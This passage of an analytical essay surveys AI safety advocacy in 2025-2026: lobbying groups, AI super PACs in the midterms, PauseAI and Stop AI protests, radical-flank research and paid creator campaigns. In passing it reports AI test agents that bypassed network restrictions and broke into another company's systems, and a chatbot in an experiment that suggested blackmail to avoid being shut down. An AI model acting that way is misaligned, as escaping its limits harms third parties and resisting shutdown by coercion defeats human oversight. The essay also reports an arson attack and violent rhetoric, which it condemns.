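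The group closed because it ran out of money. The former employee at first blamed donors hostile to advocacy, but later put more weight on the group's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early. Donors also had reason to be cautious, because failed lobbying can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research usually just wastes effort. Even so, the former employee thought donors' standard for funding advocacy was too high, and estimated that it received less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding. The former employee wanted someone to found a successor that would speak just as frankly about catastrophe.

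ControlAI can show donors a new supporter after about every second meeting. The Center for AI Policy could show them edits to draft bills, which are closer to law but slow to appear and hard to take credit for. This may have made its fundraising harder, but two groups in two countries are too few to tell whether the method or the management was responsible.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

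Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, puts the ratio at 3.6 to one and argues that an extra hour of advocacy is worth more than an extra hour of research. According to the essay, sensible precautions already exist, but governments don't require them. For example, no law requires companies that make custom DNA to check whether a customer is assembling a dangerous virus. The essay argues that governments don't act because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that those conversations haven't happened because the field gives more status and money to research.

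The ratio is a rough estimate, and the former Center for AI Policy employee thought five to one was more realistic. Even an exact ratio would only show how people divide their time. Deciding whether the next recruit should be an advocate also requires knowing what advocates achieve, which the Center for AI Policy could not say.

The essay also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. The term "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one, and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned existential risk explicitly. These counts are weak evidence of ignorance, partly because a word search can miss an argument made in other terms, but mainly because groups may leave out risks that worry them. The CeSIA head describes how about ten organisations, most of which had already called for red lines on AI, sent an international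 consultation a joint text that named no risks, because they feared that officials would otherwise dismiss the whole letter. The search therefore supports the essay's complaint about self-censorship better than its claim about low awareness.

By mid-2026, forty members of Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay says the number doubled about every five and a half months, but that can't be right for the whole period, since even one member in early 2023 would have become well over a hundred by mid-2026. The head of CeSIA counts only about three members who would push for safety even if it hurt their own interests.

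The essay's argument about repetition is more persuasive. In the best research on persuasion, a ten-minute doorstep conversation moves attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so one meeting with a busy official should achieve very little. If that is right, many politicians who signed ControlAI's statement after a single briefing were probably already sympathetic, or signed without changing their minds much.

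The head of CeSIA admits to having "skin in this game" and expects some of the essay's claims to need revision. The CeSIA head also acknowledges that some officials dismissed the risk after discussing it, so a lack of awareness does not explain their position.

### The super PACs

In the United States, AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who sat in Congress through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna supplied most of its money. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), its model was a cryptocurrency super PAC that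 had spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties.

Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, formed a few months later to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions on condition that the non-profit not spend the money on elections. But the same non-profit funds Public First's super PACs and does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't easily check whose money paid for what.

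The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. One attack advertisement was about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. A co-founder of Palantir had helped create the network that paid for the advertisement, according to WTOP News' *Cómo están influyendo Palantir y el dinero de la IA* (2026). Bores replied that he had resigned over the ICE contract.

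Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", a remark repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Much of the advertising never mentioned AI, so it could not have raised the issue's profile. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks. One group funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported the same lack of any mention of AI in that state's primaries, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quoted a Public First-backed congresswoman's advertisement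 that consisted of praise from the president.

A candidate who wins with such advertisements has no mandate on AI. The money can still influence a legislator who knows its source and fears it will be spent against them at the next election. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of Leading the Future, thought the spending was meant to intimidate. Such pressure is closer to the inside game than to a public campaign, even though the advertisements are public.

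### The November 2026 midterms

*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, gives these totals as of shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light rules, set nationally | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
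| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of whom won | 41 | 10 |

The spending totals are approximate. A tracker that Stan cites counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races.

Leading the Future won a much larger share of its races, but mostly by choosing easy ones. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* relays Leading the Future's own explanation from TechCrunch, which is that money has more effect in primaries, where voters don't yet know the candidates. Both explanations could be true. The competitive November race it spent most on was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham lost a Senate seat despite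 $4.8 million from two linked super PACs. By then Brockman had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees.

Advocates of regulation gained some experienced legislators. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state law on AI, won House seats with Public First's help. Brad Carson, the network's co-founder, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Yet seven of the network's 17 candidates lost, and Democrats were winning across the country. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe successful candidates who campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires, and report that both AI networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election.

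In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. Because that question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about a nearby data centre would have given the same answer as one afraid of extinction. In his victory speech on election night, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused technology executives of building bunkers while warning that their own product might end humanity.

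Winning candidates sometimes disagreed with Leading the Future, the network that had paid for their advertisements. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids".

Any new federal law would need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. The industry needs only 41 senators to block a bill that the group's opponents support.

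## What have protests and membership groups achieved?

Groups that protest against AI have far less money than the super PACs. PauseAI says it ran for its first three years on less than $600,000, about a hundredth of what Public First spent on the 2026 midterms. PauseAI hopes to influence politicians by showing them how many voters care about the danger, so turnout at protests matters more to it than to a lobbying group.

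### PauseAI and its neighbours

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. Its members want governments to halt the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems until somebody knows how to control them. They ask for a binding international treaty because a country that paused alone would fear falling behind others.

Volunteers did nearly all of PauseAI's work at first. At the end of 2025, a small paid team under Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer, replaced a leadership group of about twenty. PauseAI now has national chapters in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people apply to volunteer every month. The chapters choose their own activities but accept a common charter, and the central office can withdraw their right to use the name. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs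 its own staff, but in June 2026 the central organisation had only enough money to last until October. It estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive.

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, is a separate organisation with its own leaders. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, a fundraising appeal, the group describes its lobbying in Washington and its workshops where members of the public write to their representatives. It held some of these workshops during the hearings on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. It also worked with SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, to add existential risk to a campaign mostly about digital copies of performers.

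Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office, which represented some of the protesters, walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena. PauseAI's leaders, by contrast, told Wired in 2024 that they were not considering sit-ins, and one of them hoped to be "the moderate base for a lot of organizations in this space", according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024).

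Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, runs Stop the AI Race. He wants an international agreement that includes China to stop training larger models while existing ones stay in use. Researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. In the meantime, he asks the heads of the AI companies to say that they would pause if everyone else did. An executive who blames the race on competitors would find this small request awkward to refuse.

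### How many people came?

The early protests were small. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI coordinated protests in 13 countries (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*). In London, about 20 people stood outside the government's technology department. Another London protest, in the summer of 2025, drew a few dozen.

The London march of February 2026 was much bigger. About 300 people attended at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and the organisers claimed 500 over the whole day. PauseAI ran it with Pull the Plug, a new British group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, then split into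 small groups to discuss their fears. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but a picture-book artist had made a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", and one guest speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

In San Francisco, where most of the companies are based, campaigners protested at least five times between March and November 2026. In July they marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). In September they went on to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency, and they urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). The organisers timed the September protest to coincide with a large software conference (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

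KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the October protest was part of a national walkout. In November, shortly before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, protesters demanded a treaty between the two countries to ban superintelligence. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek version of an AFP report, reports that Trazzi's group had announced rallies in about 20 cities that day.

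| San Francisco protest, 2026 | Day | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| March | Saturday | A few dozen to a couple of hundred (Transformer) |
| 11 July | Saturday | Over 200 (Hindustan Times) |
| 17 September | Thursday | About two dozen (Torrez) or "dozens" (Africanews) |
| 20 October | Tuesday | About two dozen (KQED) |
| 14 November | Saturday | About 150 (Enikos) |

The weekday events were the smallest, probably more because people had to work than because of their opinions. The Saturday figures don't show steady growth either. PauseAI's British chapter marched to Downing Street in London on 21 November, and *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) put the crowd at "hundreds", about the same as in February.

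Joseph Miller, who runs the British chapter, had predicted in February that the march would look tiny beside what came next. Events in the following months should have helped him. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* lists this among the events that preceded the November march.

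Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had written about such moments in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. It named five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. It argued that trigger events amplify existing movements but don't create them. Its examples, Chernobyl and the murder of George Floyd, both involved deaths. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and most people had probably never heard of the company, so it is a poor test of how a real disaster would affect turnout.

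The 20 October walkout may have been the largest action of the year, though no single crowd was large. Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched in August, organised it in about 50 cities and campuses. It drew dozens of students at one New York college, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If the other sites were similar, between 1,000 and 3,000 people took part nationwide. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a national nurses' union, the Women's March, several climate groups and Stop the AI Race.

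### Results beyond the turnout

No government has ordered the pause that these groups want, and PauseAI US never expected protests to win one directly. It wrote in its fundraising appeal that the ultimate effect of protests was to move the Overton window for the public, which in turn affects what officials think and do. The theory is reasonable, but it makes success hard to recognise, because the window can also move for other reasons.

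Press coverage is easier to see than the protests' other effects. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the February march, and PauseAI says that newspapers in several countries later used its photographs to illustrate articles about public worry over AI. Readers of these articles see a placard demanding a pause, even if the text is about jobs or chatbots. A march of three hundred people can therefore reach a far larger audience, though nobody has measured what readers conclude from the pictures.

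PauseAI's most concrete results came from lobbying. Sixty politicians signed its British chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which accused the company of breaking a promise on safety testing. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures for a statement supporting limits on AI. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the parliament, to suggest conditional restrictions on the most capable systems. PauseAI reported all of this while asking for donations, and Benifei may have had other reasons for his suggestion.

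ControlAI could have achieved much of that list. Briefings and signed letters are mostly insider lobbying, and a few paid staff can produce them without a crowd of supporters. PauseAI's members gave it volunteers who could do this work cheaply in many countries at once, but they have not yet given any politician a reason to fear losing a seat.

Protesters with more leverage have won more. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won contractual limits on its use. These workers could withhold labour that their employers needed, but most people on PauseAI's marches had no such leverage. The September marchers tried to reach people who did by appealing to staff at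 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Would a mass movement help?

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that safety campaigners should build a popular movement. He told Transformer that their strongest assets are the credibility of their experts and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He mainly fears that a movement broad enough to draw crowds would drop the issue of extinction. Child safety and limits on data centres attract supporters, but a law on either could pass without addressing the risk of extinction. He also doubts that campaigners can explain that risk to a mass audience well enough for newcomers to contribute usefully, and admitted, "I don't have a solution to it."

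The October walkout gives his fear of drift some support. Irreplaceable wanted an AI freeze until the public had more say over the technology, a share in its profits and stronger safety rules. Students at Florida A&M University talked about surveillance and automated hiring, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. Organisers in Colorado talked about cheating in exams, the climate, jobs for programmers and a state moratorium, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Neither report mentions extinction, although Stop the AI Race was a partner in the walkout.

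At the November march in London, by contrast, all three marchers quoted by Yeni Şafak brought up human extinction. One said he knew it sounded "very crazy and very science fiction". PauseAI's British chapter organised that march on its own. Extinction risk seems to get less attention when groups devoted to it join a wider coalition than when they choose the message themselves, but a handful of interviews can't establish that.

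PauseAI's leaders take the danger of drift seriously. They avoid association with general hostility to AI, and the charter and control over the name exist partly to keep chapters focused on the subject. They also say that people who joined the February march over present harms came to support a pause on their own during the closing discussion. If so, PauseAI can draw people with other concerns about AI towards its own demand, but this account comes from the march's organisers, who are not neutral.

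Leicht's other fear, that protests could hurt experts' credibility, has less evidence to support it. Nobody has shown that officials trust Hinton or Bengio less because people chant outside OpenAI. But experts' standing took years to build and a movement could damage it quickly, so he would want good evidence of a benefit before taking that risk.

Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, that organised constituencies will shape the result, and that the law will deal with other people's concerns if campaigners against extinction stay out. He also thinks persuasion alone can never match the industry's money, so the cause needs allies who bring votes. Elmore's group acts on the same reasoning when it connects voters with their representatives and works with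 the actors' union.

One anecdote fits his case. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's Brussels conference that she agreed with the group but needed more public support before she could act. The mass letter-writing behind Britain's climate change law is better evidence, but emails from ControlAI's supporters won very few signatures for its public statement. Letters may matter only in much greater numbers, or they may do more to influence a vote in Parliament than to get a statement signed.

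A 2025 survey by the group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy and Leicht can both use this finding. For Leicht, it means that a coalition would make extinction its lowest priority. Supporters of a movement reply that extinction is already the public's lowest concern about AI, and that without allies it may not get onto the legislative agenda at all.

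Leicht and McCoy disagree about whether a law won by a broad coalition would also reduce the risk of extinction. A moratorium on new data centres might slow the training of large models, or it might move construction elsewhere. A rule on children's use of chatbots would probably do neither, but it could create a regulator that later takes on more responsibilities. Leicht's objection is strongest against laws like the chatbot rule, and McCoy's answer depends on campaigners being involved so that they can ask for more.

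### Violence and the radical flank

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. In his backpack they reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord forum over about two years, though this does not show that the group encouraged him. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

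The Center for AI Safety had already dealt with violent language from its own staff. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". The charity said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

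Researchers call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or discredit everyone who shares the cause. Two sets of experiments by overlapping teams suggest that both can happen.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants learned about either a mild protest or a more extreme one, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for the cause itself in five. Participants' earlier opinions made little difference to these effects. Participants judged the extreme actions immoral and found it harder to identify with the activists.

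*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how a radical group affects support for moderates in the same movement. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

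Together, these results suggest that a group that turns to extreme tactics tends to lose support, while a peaceful group beside it may gain some. If the results carry over to AI, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI while hurting Stop AI. They also cast some doubt on a hope that some advocates had in 2023, that Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide ban would make a six-month pause look moderate, because the contrast in the experiments came from the groups' tactics, whereas he made a radical demand.

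The benefit also depends on the audience keeping the groups apart. Simpson and his colleagues told participants that there were two groups with different methods, but newspaper readers have to distinguish PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race for themselves. After the attack on Altman's home, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) presented two of them together as anti-AI groups facing questions. Readers who merge the groups are closer to the situation Feinberg and his colleagues studied, in which an extreme act counts against the whole movement. PauseAI therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn violence quickly. The Center for AI Safety had a similar reason to part with Sherman, because people would not see the charity as more moderate than its own spokesman.

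Neither team studied AI. Most of their participants already knew what animal rights and climate campaigners want, whereas many people would first hear of the risk of extinction from AI through the extreme act. The researchers also measured opinions soon after a single description, but a criminal case can keep an attack in the news for months. They studied only members of the public, so their findings don't show how a senator would react to a group whose forum a suspect had used.

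The experiments can't show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. Transformer argues that if such messages reliably radicalised people, one might expect decades of climate warnings to have led to attacks on oil executives, and they have not. It also argues that organised politics gives anger a safer outlet. The climate comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because climate campaigners describe damage that builds up over decades and has thousands of contributors, while some AI campaigners say that a few identifiable people could kill everyone within years.

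## Do books, advertisements and online videos change minds?

A march or a briefing directly reaches a few thousand people at most. From September 2025, advocates also tried to reach millions with a book, an $8 million advertising campaign and videos by popular online creators. Most of the results they have published are sales rankings, views and subscriber counts, which measure reach rather than changes in opinion. Only a few small studies have asked people what they thought before and after seeing such material.

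### A bestseller and a documentary

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals could end human civilization. Both had spent years writing online for readers who already knew the subject. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described the book as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) quotes praise from people outside the field, including Emma Sky, a fellow at Yale's school of global affairs.

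The blunt title was deliberate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if somebody stated the case plainly. Advocates of gradual measures think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and officials willing to listen. The reviewer notes that each camp sincerely believes its message and also happens to think it makes better publicity. Neither camp's confidence is therefore strong evidence of what persuades people.

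The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One commenter there noticed that it had few Amazon reviews and wondered what the ranking meant. The list ranks books against each other in a single week, so a high place does not show how many copies people bought. Advance orders also count towards the first week, and they tend to come from an author's existing followers.

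Focus Features, a commercial distributor rather than a campaign group, released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. The film covers the promise of AI as well as the danger, but it still gave advocates a large platform. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, featured prominently in the trailer.

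The film took $1,271,825 at the American box office, about half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is little more than 100,000 people. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, so far more people saw two or three minutes of the argument than watched the whole film in a cinema.

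### Advertisements and borrowed audiences

The Future of Life Institute launched its $8 million "Protect What's Human" campaign in the United States in February 2026. Combs describes two of its one-minute advertisements in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator wonders whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and says that machines cannot raise them. In the other, the narrator praises the hands that built America, and the advertisement ends with a written call for viewers to "regulate AI". Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

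As Combs describes them, neither advertisement mentions superintelligence or extinction, although the institute had gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence a few months earlier. Some advocates, including Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), had concluded that talking about extinction was a poor way to rouse the public. Viewers convinced by the advertisements might want AI regulated without ever having heard the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

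Popular creators already have an audience, whereas advertisers have to pay for attention. ControlAI drew far more views through other creators' channels than through its own. All the videos on its YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

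Advocates also hope that viewers who trust a creator will trust her warnings about AI. People who have watched a science presenter for years may take a warning from her more seriously than the same warning from a charity they have never heard of. The creator is the source cue in this case. If she usually makes videos about animals or novels, AI risk may look less like the concern of an outgroup in San Francisco. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived in London for most of her adult life, told the Inquirer that about 70 per cent of her TikTok audience are women and that many of her viewers are in East Africa and the African diaspora. She thought these viewers might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

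Oganah was one of 11 creators in the first Frame Fellowship, which ran for eight weeks in San Francisco from January to March 2026. It offered flights, housing, a stipend and production help, according to its call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*. In return, fellows had to devote 60 per cent of what they published during those weeks to AI's effects on society. That topic could include automation at work as well as extinction, and Oganah mostly posts about jobs.

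Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, an average of about 27,000 each. It also counts as a success the San Francisco protest march that Michaël Trazzi, who runs Stop the AI Race, organised in March while he was a fellow. For its second programme, ten weeks starting in September, Frame chose 14 creators and placed some of them with advocacy and research groups. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

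Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, had the largest claimed audience of these efforts. Creators including Kyle Hill and Lindsay Nikole published videos and asked their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The charity plans to deliver the signatures to legislators. It said the creators had more than 300 million subscribers between them, but that total counts people more than once if they subscribe to several of the channels, and most subscribers to a channel do not watch any particular video. The number of people who signed would be a better measure.

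In the same weeks, it held a retreat for actors, creators and media executives, and a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. The winning song was about what people lose when machines make art, and the third-place song was about losing control of a machine.

### Who is paying?

In *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) warn that political posts that look like ordinary people's spontaneous views often come from an opaque, multimillion-dollar industry. They are writing about politics in general, but their warning also applies to videos about extinction. Viewers give an advertisement less weight because they know somebody paid for it. If they don't know that a campaign group paid for a video, they may mistake its message for the creator's independent judgement. Advocates want to use creators because audiences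 trust them, and hidden payment would exploit that trust.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. His phrase implies that donors manufactured the alarm. Some campaigners' connections are indeed hard for outsiders to see. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* says that Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, originated from the Center for AI Safety. Students who joined to protest about surveillance or exams may not have known that.

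A similar dispute arose in journalism over the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to work in newsrooms and has the Future of Life Institute among its donors. OpenAI complained when a Tarbell fellow wrote a story for NBC News that mentioned the institute, and NBC later added a disclosure, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The centre, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, says that neither it nor its donors control what the fellows write.

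Green replied similarly, saying he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views about AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of the AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and one of the book's authors. He also told the Inquirer that, despite ControlAI's sponsorship, he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Green already had a large audience and other sponsors, but a newer creator may depend much more on the movement. Sixty per cent of Frame's first fellows went on to receive money or contracts from funders that included the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. A creator whose income next year depends on a few groups that fear extinction has a reason not to become a sceptic, even if nobody tells them what to say. A label on each video would disclose the payment for that video but not this dependence.

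The industry side pays creators too. Build American AI, a non-profit with ties to the super PAC donors Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, reportedly gave influencers talking points about the threat from Chinese AI. Marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars per video, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, and one of Frame's autumn fellows went to make videos with it. The industry's conduct does not excuse hidden payments by advocates, but it does mean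 that a rule requiring clear labels would probably burden the industry more than advocates.

Even with full disclosure, creators have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI danger called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. When the video flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he justified with a detail from deep in the company's research paper. The video then drew ten million views. A title like that can be defensible and still mislead viewers about the main focus of the experiment.

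### What does an hour of attention cost?

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch tried to compare what donors get for their money from different channels. He estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each channel. Where he had no better data, he assumed they watched a third of each video. He then multiplied the minutes by scores for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how much he agreed with that message. Good channels came out at 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar.

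Those are not hours on a clock. Abramovitch gave the audience of Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, a score of 12, where an average person scores 1. Without the scores, his figures for Miles are about $1 million over ten years and 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about half an hour per dollar. His figures for ordinary advertising allow a direct comparison:

| Way of reaching people | Approximate cost per hour watched |
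|---|---|
| Robert Miles's videos | $1.90 |
| Advertisements on YouTube | $7.20 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, 2025 | $8.00 |

The advertising figures exclude production costs. An hour of viewing for Miles's videos costs about a quarter as much as an hour of advertising, and his viewers chose to watch. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the adjusted figures suggest. At YouTube's prices, the $8 million budget of "Protect What's Human" would have bought about 1.1 million hours of viewing.

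All these estimates are rough. One creator replied that Abramovitch had undercounted his short videos tenfold and overstated his costs, and that his score should have been 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. He also said Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with its whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast had about one million. Some podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising. Manifund, the funding platform that published the estimates, had a stake in the results because it was considering a fellowship for creators, and it later helped run Frame.

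The same creator raised a deeper objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. Donors ultimately want viewers to act, for example by writing to a politician or changing careers, and time spent watching is a poor guide to whether they will. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations made a video entirely about how to email one's representatives with ControlAI's online tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. He believes a much more polished video made with ControlAI, which drew 1.4 million views, produced far fewer emails.

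An email is better evidence of a video's influence than a view, because the sender had to care enough to send it. But the people who wrote may have agreed with the video before they watched it. Emails also won ControlAI very few signatures from British politicians, so, like views, they are only a step towards what the campaigners want.

### Ninety people at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at a public event at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised objections he had collected from colleagues. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

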